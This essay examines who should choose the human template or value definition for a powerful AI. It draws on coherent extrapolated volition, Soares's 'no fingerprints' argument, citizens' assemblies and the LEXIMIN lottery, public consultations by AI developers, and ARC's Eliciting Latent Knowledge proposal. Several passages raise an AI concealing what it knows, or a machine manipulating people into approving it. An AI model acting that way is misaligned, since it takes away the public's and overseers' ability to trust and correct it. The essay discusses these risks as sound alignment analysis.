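The simplest arrangement is for a small, competent group to pick the template and answer to nobody. Coherent extrapolated volition is an older proposal to find out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. In an online discussion of it, one participant suggested starting from winners of the scientific Nobel prizes instead of from everyone. The participant argued that recording billions of minds in detail might be impossible, that the attempt could cause political turmoil before the machine did anything useful, and that a few dozen similar people would be more likely to agree. The main argument was that if a select group would produce a better future for everybody, excluding everyone else from the decision was a tiny harm compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

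The practical part of this argument is even stronger for HCH, because a tree needs only one person willing to answer questions for a while. Speed may also matter if a less careful rival is close to building a powerful machine.

Other participants doubted that a gift for physics goes with good character and worried about relying on similar people with unusually large egos. The selectors could meet these objections by choosing kinder people than Nobel laureates. But Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into a machine's search for leaders are "taking over the world by proxy". He also sees no reason to extrapolate only the best people's wishes if even theirs need extrapolating before anyone can trust them.

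Surgeons' freedom to operate without a public vote would be a weak defense of the group's choice, because patients can usually refuse a surgeon and the survival of earlier patients is evidence of skill. The selectors have no comparable record of how well Hugh weighs a promise against a historian's curiosity, so when they call his moral judgment competent, they may mean little more than that they agree with it.

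### Everyone alive

Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate the wishes of all living people. He describes AI programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To support this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build the first superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear that they may be wrong about something important.

Advising these programmers to adopt American values would be as useless as their advising Yudkowsky, whom they regard as an atheistic American Jew, to implement the Qur'an. Each side needs advice that the other might follow. Yudkowsky thinks both would settle on much the same advice, which he then follows himself: don't rely on your present opinions, work out what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together, and include the whole world.

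A team that plans to copy Hugh can try the same exercise by asking whether it would want its worst enemies to pick one of their own sages and define "good" by his tree. The participant who favoured Nobel laureates admitted to preferring that al-Qaeda's programmers use all of humanity, but was happy to rely on personal judgment in choosing the laureates. This is consistent, since al-Qaeda's judgment may be worse, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust the person making the choice.

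Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the starting point. His later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, compares the problem to a dispute between two scientists about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept a machine with the other's figure built in, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither. But they might agree on a machine that weighs the evidence properly, even though each expects it to prove the other wrong. Similarly, Alice would find it much easier to persuade Carol that the machine should count everyone's extrapolated wishes than that it should follow Alice's and not Bob's.

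This argument works better for some groups than for others. Suppose a faction would have a share s of the influence if everyone were included, and a probability p of taking full control if it fought, at a cost c measured on the same scale. If it cares only about its expected influence, it will fight when

p − c > s.

A faction with 5% of the world's people and a 3% chance of winning should accept inclusion. A company that already controls the machine might have a 90% chance of winning and almost no share under inclusion, so the same reasoning favors refusing, unless fighting would do the company great harm or its staff care about fairness. The groups that most need to accept inclusion therefore have the weakest selfish reason to do so. Yudkowsky suggests arranging commitments and checks in advance, which makes sense because people are more willing to promise fairness before they know who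 will be in control.

The main objection to including everyone is that most people might be bad. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people cared about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule letting anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, since they would lose nothing by it. He concedes that his proposal doesn't exclude this outcome.

He refuses to let the programmers correct such a result, but does let them decline to run it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." One person, a Last Judge, might look at the outcome in advance and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky would also allow the programmers about three attempts at a starting point, and calculates how much influence this gives them. Picking one of three options conveys

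log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits,

which is very little compared with writing the values themselves.

In the later version, the machine works out what everyone would want, and then what the project's contributors would think of the result on reflection. They can approve or reject it, but not edit it. If they reject it, the machine tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the contributors vote against this second result too, the machine shuts down.

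The contributors still have no mandate from the public. But a power to refuse is much easier to justify than a power to choose, since nobody has a duty to build a machine they find horrifying. Selectors could accept the same limit. Some public process would choose between Hugh and Marta, and the selectors would keep only the right not to switch the machine on.

### Leaving no fingerprints

A public process takes time, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that there might not be enough. He would have liked a healthy worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of very powerful AI. Without one, he thought, whoever happens to be in the right place must prevent a catastrophe, but that small group must not directly decide how the future goes. He asked readers to imagine the Romans fixing their morals in place for the next 2,000 years. In his view, the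 group should remove the immediate danger and then leave the future to a process in which people's values can keep developing. If it did this properly, the result would not depend on who had been in the group.

This position is appealing because it separates the right to act in an emergency from the right to make a lasting decision. If a ship's captain collapses, any passenger may take the wheel to avoid the rocks, but that doesn't entitle the passenger to choose a new destination.

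A critic replied that no neutral process exists, because people's values could develop in many ways, most of them bad, and anyone who picks a good one is using their own values to do it. A defender answered that Soares meant that the people in control should not favour their own current values over everybody else's, not that the process should be free of human values.

The critic is right about neutrality, but the defender's narrower claim still holds. It suggests testing whether the future would change if other reasonable people had selected the template. HCH with a single template fails this test unless Hugh's tree and Marta's would reach nearly the same verdicts, and nobody has shown that they would. A permanently fixed definition of "good" also never hands the decision over to anyone else. A tree of cautious Hughs that gave advice only during the emergency would come much closer to what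 Soares had in mind.

Soares was fairly optimistic that the people involved would behave well. He said that serious alignment researchers tend to take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted, and that they were all trying to avoid leaving their fingerprints on the future. If so, that is reassuring about how they would use their power, but it doesn't give anyone outside the group a say, or a remedy if the researchers change their minds once they have it.

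### Drawing lots

Under sortition, or selection by lot, nobody chooses the individuals. In Ireland, a constitutional amendment had protected the ban on abortion since 1983. Public opinion later shifted, but even relatively progressive politicians avoided the subject. According to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, ordinary people broke the deadlock when a citizens' assembly recommended changing the law and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

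*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains how organizers usually draw such a panel. They invite thousands of people at random, but those who volunteer are not typical of the population. Graduates, for example, are more likely to accept. The organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and randomly draw a panel that meets all of them. But people expect a lottery to give everyone the same chance, and quotas usually make this impossible.

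Suppose ten people volunteer for a panel of two. The quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one person under 40 and one over 40. Six of the volunteers are younger graduates, two are older graduates, one is a younger non-graduate and one is an older non-graduate. A panel meets the quotas only if it pairs a younger graduate with the older non-graduate, or an older graduate with the younger non-graduate.

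Equal chances would mean 20% each, but this is impossible with six younger graduates, because 6 × 20% = 120% of the panels would have to include one of them. If the organizers toss a coin to choose the kind of panel and then draw the graduate at random, each younger graduate has only an 8.3% chance. If they instead use the first kind of panel three times in four, every graduate has the same chance.

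| Volunteers | Equal chances (impossible) | Coin toss between the two kinds | First kind three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six younger graduates | 20% each | 8.3% each | 12.5% each |
| Two older graduates | 20% each | 25% each | 12.5% each |
| One younger non-graduate | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| One older non-graduate | 20% | 50% | 75% |

The last column shows the chances under LEXIMIN, the algorithm Flanigan and colleagues developed. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas permit, then the second-lowest, and so on. Here the lowest is 12.5%, and any other mixture of the two kinds would make it lower. The older non-graduate is still six times as likely to serve as any graduate, because the quotas require somebody like that and only two non-graduates volunteered.

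Older methods filled the seats one at a time, trying not to break a quota later. LEXIMIN instead chooses among whole panels. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, adding whichever panel would most improve fairness, until no addition would help. Then it calculates how likely each panel should be and draws one. In the small example, this amounts to drawing one of the eight permitted panels at random, each with the same chance. A real pool has too many possible panels to list, and giving them all the same chance would not generally be fairest.

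Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with a widely used older method on data from ten real assemblies. One assembly had 825 volunteers for 75 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 9.1%. The volunteers least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under the older method and a 2.4% chance under LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was typically about half the equal chance.

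The algorithm makes volunteers' chances of being selected as equal as the quotas allow, but it does nothing for people who never received an invitation or threw it away. The organizers also decide which features get quotas. A panel with the right mix of ages and incomes could include nobody who thinks eating animals is wrong, so a panel on a definition of "good" would probably need a quota for moral views like that.

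Drawing a single template by lot would be a mistake. One person can't be representative, and a lottery does not screen for judgment. If 1% of people have terrible values, there is a 1% chance that the whole definition has them. A random panel of 40 would contain at least one such person with probability

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

but the chance that they would form a majority is negligible.

A more promising plan is to let a panel drawn by lot choose the template. Experts could nominate and test candidates, and the panel could study how each candidate's tree answers hard questions, including Ines's. This would let the experts judge quality but leave the choice to people with no special stake in it.

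The main objection is that the people not drawn never agreed to the lottery. Giving everyone an equal chance makes the draw fair but doesn't oblige those left out to accept its result. Ireland's legislature commissioned the assembly, and voters had the final say. A template for a machine that affects the whole world would need similar authorization worldwide, but there is no world legislature to give it. The Global Assembly of 2021 showed that a worldwide lottery is possible by drawing 100 people to discuss climate change, but governments had no obligation to follow its recommendations.

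### What companies have asked the public

AI developers have asked the public what values their systems should have, though with much less at stake than a permanent definition of "good". In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with broad support and turned them into principles.

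About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each text. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two models were about equally capable. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited this exercise.

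The same year, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. But Meta kept control over what to do with their answers.

In a 2025 survey, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people to rank alternative replies to contested requests and explain their rankings. Where their preferences conflicted with its Model Spec, OpenAI made some changes to the Spec, left others for later and rejected a few.

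All three exercises were more like consulting people on the manual than letting them choose a template. The participants commented on rules or sample answers, while the company chose the questions and decided which results to accept. A company can also consult the public again next year, whereas people who helped choose Hugh for a permanent definition could not correct a mistake. Still, the exercises show that companies can recruit a broad sample without much difficulty, though they have been much less willing to be bound by its decision.

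### Would a decent template hand the decision back?

Selectors who distrust both lotteries and committees could argue that it hardly matters who chooses Hugh, as long as he is decent. A decent Hugh would know that nobody authorized him, so the copies of him in the tree would leave the great questions to humanity, or to whoever is best placed to answer them.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, worked out a version of this idea in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The title refers to the problem of getting an AI to say truthfully what it knows, for instance whether the happy people on a camera feed are really alive and well. The proposal assumes that someone has solved this problem for questions people can understand, and then uses the answers to guide a powerful AI.

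The AI considers many possible futures, such as one in which it locks the door tonight and one in which it doesn't. A person, whom we can again call Hugh, asks what would happen to people in each of them. He then picks the future person he would most like to decide for him. This will usually be a version of himself from the next day, perhaps the one who has had dinner and not the one who missed it, but he may pick somebody wiser. Call this person H₁. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick in turn, and so on:

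Hugh → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit.

Finally, the AI chooses the action that it predicts H_limit would like best. Hugh only chooses whom to trust next and never has to judge the distant future himself. Later people in the chain may understand things that he can't.

Unlike Christiano's 2012 proposal, this version relies on people who live fairly ordinary lives while an AI protects them, gathers resources and waits for them to decide what they want. The AI doesn't need to predict their final views in detail. This version assumes that the wait is acceptable and that the people are basically reasonable.

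Small errors could still add up. If Hugh passes the decision on once a day for 30 years, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance that every step goes well is

0.9999¹⁰⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 33%.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, because people already shape their future selves day by day. That is a fair reply for someone deciding how to live, but it is less comforting to people who would have to accept the result of somebody else's chain.

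Hugh might also fail to notice manipulation. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any single step. The report suggests comparing many futures that seem equally good beforehand. If the person loves paperclips in only one of them, the AI should distrust that future. The report presents this as a best guess that needs much more work.

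Even if every step went well, the chain would not give Hugh authority he lacked at the start. If a thief gives a stolen car to a charity, the charity may use it better than the owner did, but it doesn't own the car. Hugh can pass on to H₁ only the authority he has, and the same limit applies to everyone after H₁. Each of them got their place from someone earlier in the chain, and nobody outside it ever had a vote. The problem is smaller if each person has their own AI and passes on only decisions about their own life, because people already have the right to make those decisions.

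Returning the car to its owner is different, because the owner had a right to it all along and the thief needs no right to the car to give it back. So if Hugh's tree returns the decision to everyone the decision affects, the tree's lack of authority may no longer matter. But it has to return the whole decision. If the tree chooses who counts as "everyone", which voting rule they use, or when they are wise enough to vote, Hugh still controls much of the result.

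People can also approve something after it was done without their permission, as when a company honours a contract that an employee had no power to sign. For this to work with Hugh, the public would have to approve before the machine gained much influence over what people believe, because otherwise the machine could lead them to approve.

Decency probably doesn't always lead to deference either. Suppose Hugh is convinced that factory farming is an atrocity and expects a worldwide vote to continue it. He may think handing over the decision would make him an accomplice. The more confident and conscientious he is, the harder he will find it to defer. Selectors who want a template who hands power back should therefore ask candidates what they would do if they expected the majority to choose something they found terrible, though anyone who wants the job will know which answer the selectors want.

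### Cruel people, future people and animals

Inclusion becomes harder to defend when some of the people included want others to suffer. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a particularly bad case, which Yudkowsky accepts. Suppose representatives of everybody's values bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose too that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the good future is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, then failing to agree is worth

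0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everybody else. They would do better to surrender the entire future to the cruel 1%, in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky regards this as more than enough reason not to use such a lottery as the fallback. It is an equally good reason not to draw a single template by lot from the whole population, because that lottery also gives one random person complete control.

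Excluding cruel people requires somebody to decide who is cruel. Yudkowsky's later procedure is meant to limit this power. It starts with everyone's wishes. If the contributors reject the first result, it excludes only those wishes that, if acted on with unchecked power, would disregard other people. Those who lose influence this way can hardly complain that others disregarded them, since they would have done the same.

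One could also count everyone but forbid certain outcomes regardless of the vote, as constitutions do when they ban torture. In 2004 Yudkowsky declined to do this, predicting that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. That is a good argument against a long list, but a weaker one against a very short list, since a ban on creating beings in order to torture them would be hard to regret.

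Future people can't authorize anything, and which of them will exist depends partly on what the machine does. Yudkowsky would extrapolate only people alive now, mostly for political reasons. The living can withdraw their support or start a fight, and "everyone alive" is a simple line people can agree on. If the living would on reflection want to protect others, the machine will protect them anyway. Yet he also includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they can't threaten anyone, because ignoring them would be unkind and because they will live in the future the machine shapes. People born next century will live in that future too, so the last reason also applies to them.

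Since nobody can ask future people, the selectors could avoid deciding more for them than necessary. Dora's rule of favouring reversible options would help, as would an end date for the definition itself. But leaving the future open also leaves room for cruelty. One reader of Soares's post found this the hardest part of his view, and dreaded having to choose whether to press a button that would end all suffering but lock in the reader's own opinions forever.

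Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving animals out of the starting group. People might be wrong about how much animals matter, and including them would build in the mistake. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, even dangerous to humans. And people who don't care about animals might resent having to give them a share. He acknowledges that the first two reasons could equally justify extrapolating only the people who built the machine, so his case depends mainly on the third. He hopes that a minority who care strongly about animals could protect them, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once very advanced AI existed.

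Animals can't be included in HCH as nodes, since a cow can't answer a question about promises or split it into smaller ones. They could enter the definition only through the concern of Hugh or whoever else sits at the nodes. A worldwide vote for Hugh might satisfy every person who objected that nobody had authorized him, but animals would have had no part in it, and their welfare would depend entirely on his judgment.
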